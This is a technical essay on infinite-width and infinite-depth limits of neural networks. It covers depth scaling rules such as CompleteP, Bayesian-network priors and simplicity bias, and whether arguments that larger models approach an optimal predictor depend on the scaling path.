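In *Tensor Programs VI*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose $\alpha=1/2$ and called the result Depth-muP. The learning rate of each block falls as $1/\sqrt L$ under Adam but stays constant under plain gradient descent, because there the multiplier already makes the gradients smaller. Both $\alpha=1/2$ and $\alpha=1$ let the features change by order one, but $\alpha=1/2$ also keeps the random initial contributions as large as stability allows, which makes neighbouring layers compute more varied features. The rule worked in networks with up to 1,024 blocks.

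The classification by Yang and colleagues covers only blocks with a single layer of weights, but transformer blocks have more. For deeper blocks, they found drawbacks in every infinite-depth limit they considered.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue for $\alpha=1$ instead, and call their version CompleteP. Their reason is easiest to see in a block that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $w_2w_1h$. One training step changes the product of the weights by

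$$w_2\,\Delta w_1+w_1\,\Delta w_2+\Delta w_1\,\Delta w_2.$$

A linear approximation includes the first two terms but omits the last. With 100 blocks and $\alpha=1/2$, each weight moves by about 0.1, so the first two terms are about 0.1 and the last is 0.01. With 10,000 blocks, the last term is a hundredth the size of the others. At $\alpha=1$, the weights move by order one, and all three terms stay comparable in size at any depth.

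At $\alpha=1/2$, each block of a very deep network becomes lazy in its own weights, so it can't use its own nonlinearity while it learns. As with units in NTP, many blocks each move a little and their effects add up, but here the features of the network as a whole still change by order one. Dey and colleagues reason that the best settings for a shallow network also depend on the nonlinear part of each block's learning, so those settings won't suit a deep network in which it has disappeared.

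An engineer who tunes a model with 2 layers and then trains one with 128 would apply the following factors in addition to muP's rules for width.

| Setting under AdamW | muP | $\alpha=1/2$ | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on each block's output | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Learning rate of weights inside blocks | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Small constant in Adam's formula, inside blocks | 1 | 1/8 | 1/64 |

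CompleteP also raises the weight decay in proportion to width, the choice that Kosson and colleagues found to work better.

Dey and colleagues first trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best base learning rate and initial weight size shifted with depth under SP, muP and $\alpha=1/2$, but stayed about the same under CompleteP. They then trained larger models on 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the validation losses of two models with 1.5 billion parameters, excluding token embeddings, both using settings tuned at 2 layers.

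| Shape | muP | $\alpha=1/2$ | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Width 832, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

By their estimate, CompleteP saved 11.8 percent of the computation that muP needed to reach the same loss with the first shape, and 34.4 percent with the second. The $\alpha=1/2$ rule did worse than no depth rule. Part of CompleteP's advantage comes from reusing settings, so a developer who retunes muP at each depth would probably gain less from switching. The models are also small by current standards.

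The choice of scaling also affected which shapes looked good. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, using SP, found that transformers did best when their width was about 100 times their depth, although many other shapes came close. Many developers have since kept that proportion as models grow. Dey and colleagues point out that such studies put deep models at a disadvantage because the settings suited shallow ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP models stayed within 1 percent of the best loss as long as their width was at least 12 times their depth, while muP models needed a width of at least 39 times their depth.

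The best shapes they found had 16 layers at width 512, 24 at width 1,024 and 32 at width 1,984. Over this range, depth grew roughly as the square root of width. Three sizes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that in the most efficient scaling, depth grows, but more slowly than width.

### More attention heads or larger ones?

Widening a transformer is ambiguous in another way. Its attention layers consist of separate heads, each of which determines how much every token draws on the others. The heads' combined size usually equals the width. The largest GPT-3 has 96 heads of size 128, so an engineer could double its width by doubling either the number of heads or their size.

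An attention head scores a pair of tokens by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. If each vector has $d$ entries, the dot product has a magnitude of about $\sqrt d$ before training, when the vectors are unrelated, and can grow to about $d$ once training aligns them. muP therefore divides the score by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$.

If the head size $d$ grows while the number of heads stays fixed, the starting attention scores under muP's rule are about $1/\sqrt d$. This is 0.09 at $d = 128$ and vanishes in the limit, so every head starts by attending evenly to all tokens. The random differences between heads also average out in this limit, so all the heads learn the same thing and a layer with many heads works like one with a single head.

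Under the usual rule, the attention scores start at order one and the heads differ. But aligned changes in the queries and keys would make the scores grow like $\sqrt d$, so the queries and keys may move only by about $1/\sqrt d$. They therefore freeze as $d$ grows, for the same reason that hidden units freeze under NTP, although the scores can still change.

If instead we keep the head size fixed and add heads, each head keeps its own random initialization. The layer's output becomes an average over heads, and a probability distribution over heads describes the limit, much as a distribution over units does in mean-field scaling. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan analysed these limits in 2024. Dey and colleagues used heads of size 64 throughout, so their wider models had more heads, from 4 at width 256 to 31 at width 1,984. The largest GPT-3 model has 8 times as many heads as the smallest,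 and each head is twice as large.

### Longer training on more data

The amount of computation in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation if they increase both at about the same rate, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. The number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth, so with a fixed depth-to-width ratio, 100 times as much computation means about 10 times as many parameters and tokens, but only about 2.2 times the width and depth.

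| Quantity | Growth |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 10-fold |
| Training tokens | 10-fold |
| Width | 2.2-fold |
| Depth | 2.2-fold |

On this path, the number of tokens, which is the batch size times the number of steps, grows much faster than width.

If the batch size stays the same, the number of steps grows 10-fold. Growth in proportion to the square root of width, here about 1.5-fold, would be enough to keep NTP features from freezing. Longer runs also take muP networks further from their limit, since Vyas and colleagues found in 2023 that networks of different widths drifted apart late in training. If the batch size grows 10-fold instead, the interference between examples that Kosson and colleagues described gets stronger relative to each example's own contribution. Splitting the growth between steps and batch size doesn't help, because at least one must still grow 3.2-fold, which is faster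 than width.

The theory behind CompleteP also assumes a fixed number of tokens, as Dey and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments suggest that its predictions still hold fairly well when this assumption is not met. At 20 tokens per parameter, the choice of base learning rate mattered less than in the short runs, and CompleteP still reached lower losses than the other rules without retuning. At 200 tokens per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters and 125 layers had a loss of 2.497 under CompleteP and 2.537 under muP. With 24 layers, the losses were 2.443 and 2.451. These results show that the rule remains useful when training time grows with the model, but they don't show that such models converge to a limit.

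Not every setting carries over so easily, as the shift in the best weight decay that Qiu and colleagues found in longer runs shows.

Theorists have begun to study what happens when the amount of data grows too. Li analyzes untrained linear networks in which the number of examples, $m$, goes to infinity along with width $n$ and depth $L$. Random weights distort the table of similarities between examples, and the distortion of the whole table depends on $Lm/n$ instead of $L/n$. For a network with 96 layers of width 12,288, $Lm/n$ reaches 1 at only 128 examples. A depth-to-width ratio small enough to limit distortion for a single input may therefore be too large for a whole dataset.

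According to Li, most work still keeps data and training time finite because the full joint limit is technically difficult. Li also asks whether the steady fall in loss as training compute increases might be the rate at which networks converge to such a limit. Similarly, the error of many numerical approximations falls as a power of the number of steps. If the idea is right, the exponent would depend on the scaling path. To establish this, someone would first have to show that the path has a limit.

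## Does a Bayesian network's preference for simple functions depend on the scaling too?

A Bayesian network's preference for simple functions depends on how its output weights are scaled. If they scale as one over the square root of the width, an infinitely wide Bayesian network is a kernel method, and its hidden features don't adapt to the data. If they scale as one over the width, the features do adapt, and a network of fixed depth can learn any function that a moderately sized network can compute from a moderate amount of data. It is less clear whether networks trained by gradient descent behave like either of these Bayesian networks.

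### Sampling a network instead of training it

A Bayesian network involves no training steps. In principle, you could sample its weights by drawing them all at random many times and keeping only the draws that fit the training examples. The prior is the distribution of all the draws, and the posterior is the distribution of the draws you keep.

This procedure gives every network that fits the data the same weight, so any preference among functions that fit must come from the prior. If two functions both fit the data and one comes up a thousand times as often as the other among the random draws, it also comes up a thousand times as often among the networks that are kept.

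Such preferences can be strong. One example is a single unit with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. Randomly drawn weights are all negative with probability 1/128, and the unit then outputs 0 for every input. But there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, ways to assign 0 or 1 to the 128 possible inputs, so a function picked at random from these would practically never be constant.

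### The Gaussian-process limit

In 1994 Radford Neal worked out what the prior becomes when a network with one hidden layer gets infinitely wide. The network is the earlier $f(\xi)=m\sum_i v_i\,\phi(u_i\xi)$ with the neural tangent multiplier, $m=1/\sqrt n$. By the central limit theorem, its output follows a bell curve. The outputs at several inputs follow a joint bell curve. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process, and its covariance describes it completely:

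$$k(\xi,\xi')=\mathbb E\big[\phi(u\xi)\,\phi(u\xi')\big].$$

The result requires the weight distribution to narrow as the network widens, as Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020) point out in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*. Neal proved that the limit exists, and Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, calculated its covariance for certain nonlinearities. In 2018 two groups extended the limit to deep networks.

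If we condition on the training data, the average prediction is $k(\xi)^\top\mathbf K^{-1}\mathbf y$. The same formula, with the tangent kernel in place of $k$, gives the prediction at the end of training in the kernel limit when the initial output is zero. For one hidden layer, $k$ is the first of the two terms in the tangent kernel.

Neal saw an advantage in this limit because, with such a prior, a network doesn't have to be small to avoid overfitting. But as Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) recall in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, he also called the limit "disappointing" because the hidden units of an infinite network don't represent hidden features.

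To see why, hold the hidden weights fixed and draw only the output weights. The outputs then follow a bell curve with covariance

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(u_i\xi)\,\phi(u_i\xi').$$

The hidden weights affect the outputs only through this average. In a very wide network, the average is practically the same for every draw of the hidden weights, by the law of large numbers. Every draw is therefore about equally likely to fit any given data, so throwing away the networks that don't fit leaves the distribution of hidden weights as it was.

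### What the fixed features cost

Aitchison's *Why bigger is not always better* (2019) suggested that this is why infinitely wide Bayesian networks had done worse on images than ordinary trained ones. A finite network has a slightly different kernel for each draw of its hidden weights, so the data can make some kernels more probable than others. In deep linear networks, Aitchison found that the kernel's variance between draws is proportional to $(L+1)/n$, which is nearly the depth-to-width ratio that Roberts and Yaida use.

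Aitchison first tested the idea on a linear network with one hidden layer, 20 training inputs and ten outputs. A second random network produced the targets from altered versions of the inputs. Aitchison multiplied the inputs by 100 in one test and replaced all but the first number in each input with zero in the other. The prior was therefore wrong for the data, as it usually is in practice. In both tests, performance improved with width up to a point and then got worse.

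Aitchison also trained a 34-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and compared its features with those of the infinitely wide Bayesian network. Before training, the order of image pairs by similarity was much the same in both networks. After training, the correlation between the two networks' similarities was about 0.5 in the first layer and almost zero in the last ones, where the trained network represented images with the same label similarly. The infinite network therefore describes the trained one poorly, but this comparison doesn't show that the difference explains the gap in accuracy.

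The freezing of the features also depends on sampling the weights from the posterior. Aitchison showed that if we instead choose the single most probable set of weights in a deep linear network, the features change to match the labels at any width. Such weights are unlike typical posterior samples, so a network optimized to reach them may not behave like a Bayesian network.

A wider network can represent more functions, which may hide the harm from a less flexible kernel. To separate the two effects, Pleiss and Cunningham studied deep Gaussian processes, which replace each unit with a random function so flexible that even one unit per layer can represent almost any function. These models often did best at width 1 or 2. Ordinary networks need more units, and with a penalty on large weights, which acts as the prior, they did best with at most 16 hidden units on small datasets and about 500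 on CIFAR-10. Without the penalty, performance didn't always decline at larger widths.

Aitchison proposed keeping some layers narrow, so that the kernel stays random even when the other layers are infinitely wide. Agrawal and colleagues proved that such a network converges to a chain of Gaussian processes. The features can also be kept flexible in another way, with every layer wide.

### Smaller output weights

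If we replace the multiplier $1/\sqrt n$ with $1/n$, as in mean-field scaling, the features depend on the data at any width. We can see this in the linear network from earlier, $f=m\,u\cdot v$, with a single training example of input 1 and target $y$. Let $q=|u|^2/n$ be the mean square of the hidden weights, which is close to 1 under the prior.

For given hidden weights, the output follows a bell curve with variance $m^2nq$. Multiplying the prior probability of $q$ by the probability of the output $y$ gives the posterior. Apart from constants and a term that matters only in narrow networks, its logarithm is

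$$\frac n2(\log q-q)-\frac12\log q-\frac{y^2}{2m^2nq}.$$

The first term comes from the prior and grows with $n$. With $m=1/\sqrt n$, the other terms, which come from the data, don't grow. The prior therefore wins in a wide network, and $q$ stays at 1. With $m=1/n$, the last term becomes $-ny^2/2q$, which grows as fast as the prior's. The posterior then concentrates at

$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4y^2}}2.$$

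The table gives the average of $q$ under the posterior for a target of 2.

| Width | Multiplier $1/\sqrt n$ | Multiplier $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.03 | 2.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.0003 | 2.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.000003 | 2.56 |

With the larger multiplier, about 1 percent of random wide networks have an output between 1.9 and 2.1, so a network needs no unusual features to fit the example. With the smaller one, typical outputs shrink to zero as the network widens, so a network whose output reaches 2 must have unusual weights throughout. The probability of drawing such a network falls roughly like $e^{-1.09n}$, which is too small to find one by drawing random networks and discarding those that don't fit. Researchers instead use other sampling methods or calculate the posterior directly.

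### Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

All this would matter more for ordinary networks if gradient descent arrived at functions in much the same way as random sampling. Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis argued in 2020 that it does. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* summarizes their argument as saying that simple functions occupy a larger volume of weight space than complex ones, and that training is more likely to end at functions with larger volumes.

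The evidence for the first step is partly mathematical. For the single unit described above, Mingard and colleagues proved that the number of inputs for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. Only a few functions output 1 for very few inputs, so each of those functions gets a large share of the probability. For small multilayer networks, Louis's group repeatedly sampled random weights and found that simple functions came up far more often than complex ones.

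To test the second step, Mingard and colleagues trained networks many times on the same images from different starting weights. They treated two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to a fixed set of test images. A typical experiment used handwritten digits sorted into two classes, with 10,000 for training and 100 for testing, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions. They counted how often training produced each function and estimated how often random sampling would. The two probabilities correlated closely, and both were highest for functions with few errors. Smaller differences between them remained and depended on the training settings.

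Direct sampling would have taken far too long, so they estimated the sampling probabilities with the Gaussian process. The experiments therefore compare gradient descent with random sampling under the larger output weights, at infinite width. The tasks were also fairly easy, and that limit does well on them. In an April 2026 comment on *The Paper That Killed Deep Learning Theory* (2026), a researcher noted that kernel limits generalize on handwritten digits but don't find the correct algorithm for modular addition (addition as on a clock face), while the mean-field limit does.

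### Are all simple functions likely?

In a 2021 discussion on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, one participant doubted that the result would extend to harder tasks, arguing that sampling a very wide network amounts to using a Gaussian process, which can't learn features. A comment in a related thread cited measured gaps between networks and their tangent kernels of 0.5 percent on handwritten digits, 13 percent on CIFAR and 18 percent on part of ImageNet. Another commenter replied that there was no evidence that trained networks consistently beat the matching Gaussian process by much across a wide range of tasks, but conceded that the tests so far had been small.

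The participant who raised the doubt also separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Every function with a large volume in weight space is simple.
- Every simple function has a large volume in weight space.

Mingard and colleagues rely on a bound related to work by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which supports only the first claim. It has the form

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, and $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The constants $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$.

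The bound holds because a likely function always has a short description. Anyone who knows how the network turns weights into functions can list the functions from most to least probable. At most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so about 10 bits are enough to identify any of them by its position in the list.

This holds for almost any way of turning weights into functions, even a network that could compute only linear functions. The likely functions of such a network would all be simple, but it could never produce most simple functions.

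We need the second claim to guarantee that a network learns simple functions. Suppose we predict each new label by a vote among all the functions that fit the labels so far, weighted by their prior probabilities. Whenever the vote is wrong, we eliminate functions with at least half of the remaining probability. We never eliminate the true function $f$, so the vote makes at most $\log_2(1/P(f))$ mistakes. If $f$ has a 20-bit description and a probability of $2^{-20}$, that is at most 20 mistakes. If its probability is $10^{-50}$, which the Levin-type bound also allows, the limit rises to 166.

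Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight, satisfies both claims. It assigns each function a probability of at least about $2^{-K(f)}$, so the number of mistakes it makes while learning a function is never much larger than the length of the function's shortest description. Nobody had proved a similar result for neural networks. The participant suspected that such a result would be false for the kernel limits, and that some simple functions would require far too much data.

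### Do learned features help only narrow networks?

Mingard replied in the 2021 discussion that learned features are useful because they let a network be smaller, not because they help it generalize. If we freeze the early layers at random values and train only the last layer, a very narrow network can't represent the function it needs, but a very wide one can because its random layers already contain enough variety. An ImageNet picture contains about 200,000 numbers, and the layers of a typical classifier are at least a hundred times narrower, so the classifier has to learn features. Mingard called this a conjecture and said that testing it would require comparing trained networks with randomly sampled ones of the same finite width.

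The other participant saw no reason why the two kinds of network should generalize equally well. A combination of random functions that behaves like a car detector on the training images may still do worse on new images than a unit that detects cars.

They also disagreed about whether a very wide network would learn features if we sampled all its weights. Mingard thought it might, since the Gaussian process describes only the outputs, not the weights inside the network. The other participant later found a derivation showing that, in the infinite-width limit, the posterior differs from the prior only in the last layer. So with the larger output weights, the network doesn't learn features. With the smaller ones, sampling changes the hidden weights at any width, as the linear example shows, so a randomly sampled network can learn features.

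### A proof for the smaller scaling

In April 2026, a commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* (2026) wrote that simpler functions generally have more prior weight wherever Bayesian networks generalize well. But the commenter doubted that these networks always generalize well, and thought they probably don't under the scaling that gives a Gaussian process. The commenter also argued that a function's simplicity for a network should be measured by the size of the circuit that computes it, not the length of its shortest program. A short program may run for a very long time, which a network of fixed depth can't imitate.

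Two months later, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, gave a proof for the smaller output weights. They measure how costly a function is by

$$s=\limsup_{n\to\infty}\left(-\frac1n\log P_n\right),$$

where $P_n$ is the probability that a random network of width $n$ approximates the function to a chosen accuracy. In the linear example with a target of 2, $s$ is about 1.09 if we require a nearly exact fit.

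The theorem covers functions of $d$ inputs, each 1 or −1, and networks of fixed depth with a bounded nonlinearity. An infinitely wide network can learn such a function from a number of examples polynomial in $d$ if and only if a network of width polynomial in $d$ can compute it to within a small error. These two conditions are also equivalent to $s$ growing at most polynomially in $d$. This is a version of the second claim, in which a function is "simple" if a small network can compute it.

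The proof that small networks have a low penalty works by cloning units. A network of width 10,000 can imitate one with 10 hidden units by using 1,000 slightly noisy copies of each. The copies need to resemble only 10 units, so the penalty per unit of width stays low however wide the network gets. For the other direction, Vaintrob and Hänni show how to pick a limited number of units from an infinitely wide network and build a small network that gives nearly the same output for every input.

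The corresponding result is false under the Gaussian-process scaling. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of the inputs in a chosen group are −1. A network with one hidden layer can compute it with roughly one hidden unit per input in the group. But with 30 inputs there are about 155 million groups of 15, and because the random first-layer weights are drawn the same way for every input, the kernel gives each group the same share of a fixed total variance. Kernel regression therefore needs an enormous number of examples to find the right group. Vaintrob and Hänni cite earlier proofs that this number grows faster than any power of $d$.

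This is strong evidence against Mingard's conjecture that features matter only for compression. Both networks are infinitely wide, so neither lacks units, but the one that learns features needs far fewer examples to learn some functions.

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent would find these solutions, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim it does. The bounds also grow so quickly with depth that they are useful only for networks with two or three layers, as Vaintrob explains in *Generalization and Infinite Width* (2026), a post about the result. Vaintrob and Hänni hope to remove this dependence on depth by adding an assumption about how smoothly the network responds to its inputs.

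Vaintrob also speculates that large networks may resemble the mean-field limit even when their prior has the larger output weights. A language model has to perform many tasks with the same limited set of weights, so the tasks compete for them. This competition could restrain each task's weights as strongly as a narrower prior would, and each part of the network would then behave as if it had the smaller scaling.

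## Do arguments that larger models approach an optimum assume a particular limit?

Most of these arguments do assume a particular limit, though they are seldom stated with the limit specified. They start from some ideal, such as the best possible predictor, and conclude that large enough models will share its properties. That follows only if the way we enlarge the models leads to the ideal, and a network can approach quite different limits depending on how we widen it. One version of the argument still holds, because a model that does reach the best possible predictions must make the same predictions as any other perfect predictor. People usually state the argument from prediction without mentioning width, so connecting it to width limits is an inference.

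### The arguments

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, gave the boldest version of the argument in an online discussion. Wentworth imagined a system that has a complete low-level model of physics and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. Wentworth argued that no other method can predict better, so anything that keeps improving until it predicts as well as possible must end up behaving like this system. When another participant asked for a standard reference, Wentworth replied that there wasn't one because the argument takes only a sentence.

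*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) applies the same ideal to human values. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". Similarly, a perfect predictor could contain all the information about what people want, with no easy way for engineers to find it.

Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, makes the looser claim that as neural networks absorb more data and computation, they generalize and become "more Bayesian as problems get harder".

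Other arguments infer a system's structure from its success. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved the good regulator theorem, which concerns a device that observes a system and acts to keep some outcome steady. For example, a heater might keep a room's temperature steadiest by running on high when the room is cold, on low when it is cool, and not at all when it is warm. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. They called such a regulator a model of the system, but this is a weak sense of "model", since a table listing one heater setting for each of the three room states would qualify.

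Selection theorems, discussed in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), have a similar form. They assume that some process favours whatever scores highest, and derive what properties the winner must have. A standard result about betting is a simple example. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and a bettor repeatedly stakes a fixed share of her money on heads at even odds. Her money grows fastest in the long run if she stakes 20 percent, which is twice the probability minus one. If we know her growth rate is the best possible, we can infer from her stake that she acts as though the probability were 60 percent.

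Applying such theorems to a trained network requires assuming that scale makes the network optimal, or close enough. How close it must be depends on the property. A bettor who stakes 15 percent still gets 94 percent of the best growth rate, but acts as though the probability were 57.5 percent. Some newer theorems don't require optimal performance. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent reliably achieves a wide range of goals, we can recover a predictive model of its environment from its choices, and that this model gets more accurate as the agent's failure rate falls.

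Convergence theorems describe what training reaches, instead of assuming that it reaches an optimum. In the kernel limit, training can fit every example exactly. For muP, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that if training converges, it reaches a minimum of the training loss.

The last step of their proof is short. Training changes the output weights by a sum over examples, in which each example's features appear multiplied by its error signal $\chi_i$. Once the weights stop moving, this sum must be zero:

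$$\sum_i \chi_i\,x^L(\xi_i)=0.$$

Chen and colleagues show that in an infinitely wide muP network, no example's features are ever a weighted combination of the other examples' features, so the sum can be zero only if every $\chi_i$ is zero. Most of the proof shows that the features stay linearly independent as they change. It assumes that the nonlinearity is smooth, as tanh is, and that certain coincidences among the inputs do not occur.

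The theorem doesn't show that training converges. With cross-entropy loss, training can't converge to any finite point, because $\chi_i$ shrinks as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero.

Finally, researchers fit formulas to the losses of trained models. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 is

$$\text{loss}=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

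where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms vanish and the loss falls to 1.69. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret this constant as the unpredictability of the text itself, which would make it the loss of the best predictor.

### Four premises

These arguments concern different optima.

| Argument | Optimum | Conclusion about large models |
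|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Best predictor | They behave like Bayesian updating on physics |
| Good regulator and selection theorems | Best score on a task | Their behaviour or structure reflects the task |
| Convergence theorems | Training-loss minimum | They fit the training examples |
| Fitted scaling laws | Lowest loss on the fitted path | Their loss approaches a known constant |

To get from any of them to a claim about the models that developers build, we need something like four premises:

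1. Making models larger defines one sequence of models.
2. The sequence has a limit.
3. The limit is the optimum in question.
4. Real models are close to the limit in the property that matters.

Wentworth's claim about the distant future does not assume closeness, but anyone who uses it to predict how a particular model will behave must also assume closeness.

### Many ways to grow

The limit a network approaches as it widens depends on the rule for widening it. Chen and colleagues mention an extreme case, in which mean-field scaling is extended to deep networks in the most direct way, by averaging over units in every layer after the first. With more than four layers, the features and gradients then vanish as the width grows. This sequence of networks has a limit, but the limit is useless because its gradient is zero at initialization, so it never learns anything.

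The natural reply is that nobody builds models that way. Developers compare scalings and keep the ones that work, so we should consider only paths on which the loss keeps falling. This is a good reply to the extreme case, and it also excludes the NTP image classifiers that got worse as they widened, since a developer would notice and change the scaling.

But this kind of selection doesn't narrow the choice to one scaling rule. In the comparison by Everett and colleagues, the largest models under SP, NTP and muP reached losses within about 1 percent of one another once each layer had its own learning rate. A developer who looks only at the loss has little reason to prefer one scaling, even if they would behave differently at much greater widths. Developers also choose among models they can afford to train, and the best rule at today's sizes may not be the best at larger ones. If they change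 the rule whenever it stops working, the models still form a sequence, but theorems about a fixed scaling rule no longer describe it.

### A falling loss always has a limit

Some sequences of increasingly large networks have no limiting network, such as those in standard parameterization (SP) trained with squared error at a learning rate proportional to one over the square root of the width. When depth, data and training time grow together, it is mostly unknown whether a limit exists.

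A defender of the prediction argument can answer that the argument is only about how well the network predicts, so the network itself doesn't need a limit. If each new model has a lower expected loss than the one before, the losses must converge, because a decreasing sequence that can't go below zero always converges. This is true even if the weights and features don't converge.

I think this reply succeeds, but it doesn't show that larger models approach an optimum. Losses of 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on keep falling but converge to 2, even if the best predictor has a loss of 1.

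Suppose, though, that the loss does fall to the lowest possible value. For cross-entropy we can write

$$\text{expected loss}=H+\text{average of } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,q),$$

where $p^*$ is the true distribution of the next token given the preceding text, $q$ is the model's prediction, and $H$ is the unpredictability that remains when we know $p^*$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore has $q=p^*$ on practically all text from the distribution, whatever path produced it.

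There is also a version for imperfect models. If the loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, then the probability the model gives to any chosen set of next tokens is wrong by at most 0.1 on average. (The bound is the square root of half the excess loss.)

The conditional form of Wentworth's argument is sound whatever the model's width, architecture or parameterization. The only difficulty is establishing that the condition holds. The result also covers only the model's predictions on text that resembles the training distribution, not how the model computes them.

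### Fitting the same data in different ways

The premise that the limit is the optimum is easiest to satisfy when "optimum" means the minimum of the training loss. Both kinds of width limit can reach this minimum, so we learn little from knowing that a limit does. A small extension of the earlier linear network shows this exactly.

Let there be two inputs, and give each its own copy of the network $m\,u\cdot v$, so that

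$$f(\xi)=w_1\xi_1+w_2\xi_2,\qquad w_j=m\,u_j\cdot v_j.$$

We train it by gradient flow with squared error on one example, with inputs $(2,1)$ and target 10. Each $w_j$ obeys the equations we solved for the single network, except that its input $\xi_j$ now multiplies the error. Starting from zero, the solution is

$$w_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt g}\sinh\!\big(2\sqrt g\,\xi_j\tau\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the error added up over time and $g$ is the constant from before, $1/n$ under neural tangent scaling and 1 under mean-field scaling. As $g$ goes to zero, this becomes $w_j=2\xi_j\tau$, so the two weights stay in the ratio 2 to 1. With $g=1$, the hyperbolic sine makes the larger weight grow disproportionately. Training stops when $2w_1+w_2=10$.

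| | Kernel limit | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 4 | 4.34 |
| $w_2$ | 2 | 1.31 |
| Output for the training example $(2,1)$ | 10 | 10 |
| Output for the new input $(0,1)$ | 2 | 1.31 |
| Output for the new input $(1,-2)$ | 0 | 1.71 |
| Hidden features | Unchanged | Changed |

Both networks are infinitely wide and fit the example perfectly, but they give different outputs on new inputs. In the kernel limit, training can't change the output for $(1,-2)$ because that input is orthogonal to the training example. The mean-field network relies mainly on the coordinate that was larger in the training example, and its output for $(1,-2)$ changes during training.

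Which of the two limits predicts better depends on the correct weights. The mean-field network is closer if they are $(5,0)$, so that only the first input matters, and the kernel limit is exactly right if they are $(4,2)$.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained perceptrons with three hidden layers. They trained on ten CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and cars, at widths from 8 to 4,096. The training loss fell below 0.05 under every scaling they tested. The features barely changed in wide SP networks. They changed under the deep version of mean-field scaling but became nearly redundant, while under muP they changed and stayed diverse. The experiment used too few photographs to show which network would classify new ones best, and Chen and colleagues leave generalization to future work.

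The convergence theorems also apply only to very wide networks. Tsipory and colleagues prove that the expected training loss of their networks with injected noise falls exponentially to a floor. Less noise lowers the floor but requires more width. Up to constants and slowly growing factors, the width must be at least the square of the number of examples, which is a million units per layer for 1,000 examples. Language models have far more training tokens than units, so this theorem doesn't explain why training them succeeds.

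### With unlimited data, a kernel can get there too

A strong objection to making much of these differences is that, with unlimited data, a kernel limit and a feature-learning limit may lead to the same predictions. The choice of scaling would then change only how fast the network reaches those predictions and what happens inside it. Some kernels are rich enough that weighted sums of their similarity functions can approximate any continuous function. With suitable regularization, regression with such a kernel under squared error converges to the best predictor as the number of examples grows. Many tangent kernels of nonlinear networks are this rich.

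This seems right to me, so frozen features alone don't refute the argument from prediction. But one method can need far more data than another to reach the same error. If the power laws that Vyas and colleagues fitted for pictures of dogs and horses continued, cutting the error tenfold would take about 1,800 times as much data with the NTP network and 50,000 times as much with the infinite-width kernel. For parity functions, the gap grows faster than any power of the number of inputs. Two methods with the same endpoint may therefore differ on any dataset that people could collect.

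Accepting the objection also means giving up any conclusion about the model's internal structure. A kernel's prediction is a sum over stored training examples, weighted by their similarity to the new input, so with enough examples it could match the predictions of a perfect physics simulation without doing any simulation itself.

No theorem in this literature shows that the muP limit is the best predictor. muP is defined by how much each layer changes, not by whether those changes help. The result by Vaintrob and Hänni comes closest, but it applies to networks sampled at random under the mean-field scaling, not to networks trained by gradient descent. Whether the two behave alike is still disputed.

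### What the fitted constant measures

The constant in a scaling law estimates the loss that models approach when they are scaled up in one particular way, including the rules for setting initialization, learning rate and training length. It is not direct evidence of what large models would approach if those rules were different.

A fitted constant of 1.69 could mean that the best possible loss on some text is 1.69 and the models approach it, or that the best possible loss is 1.59 and the models' loss levels off 0.10 above that because of how the developer enlarges them. Loss measurements from models enlarged this way can't distinguish the two cases, because the formula doesn't separate the unpredictability of text from a permanent shortcoming of the models.

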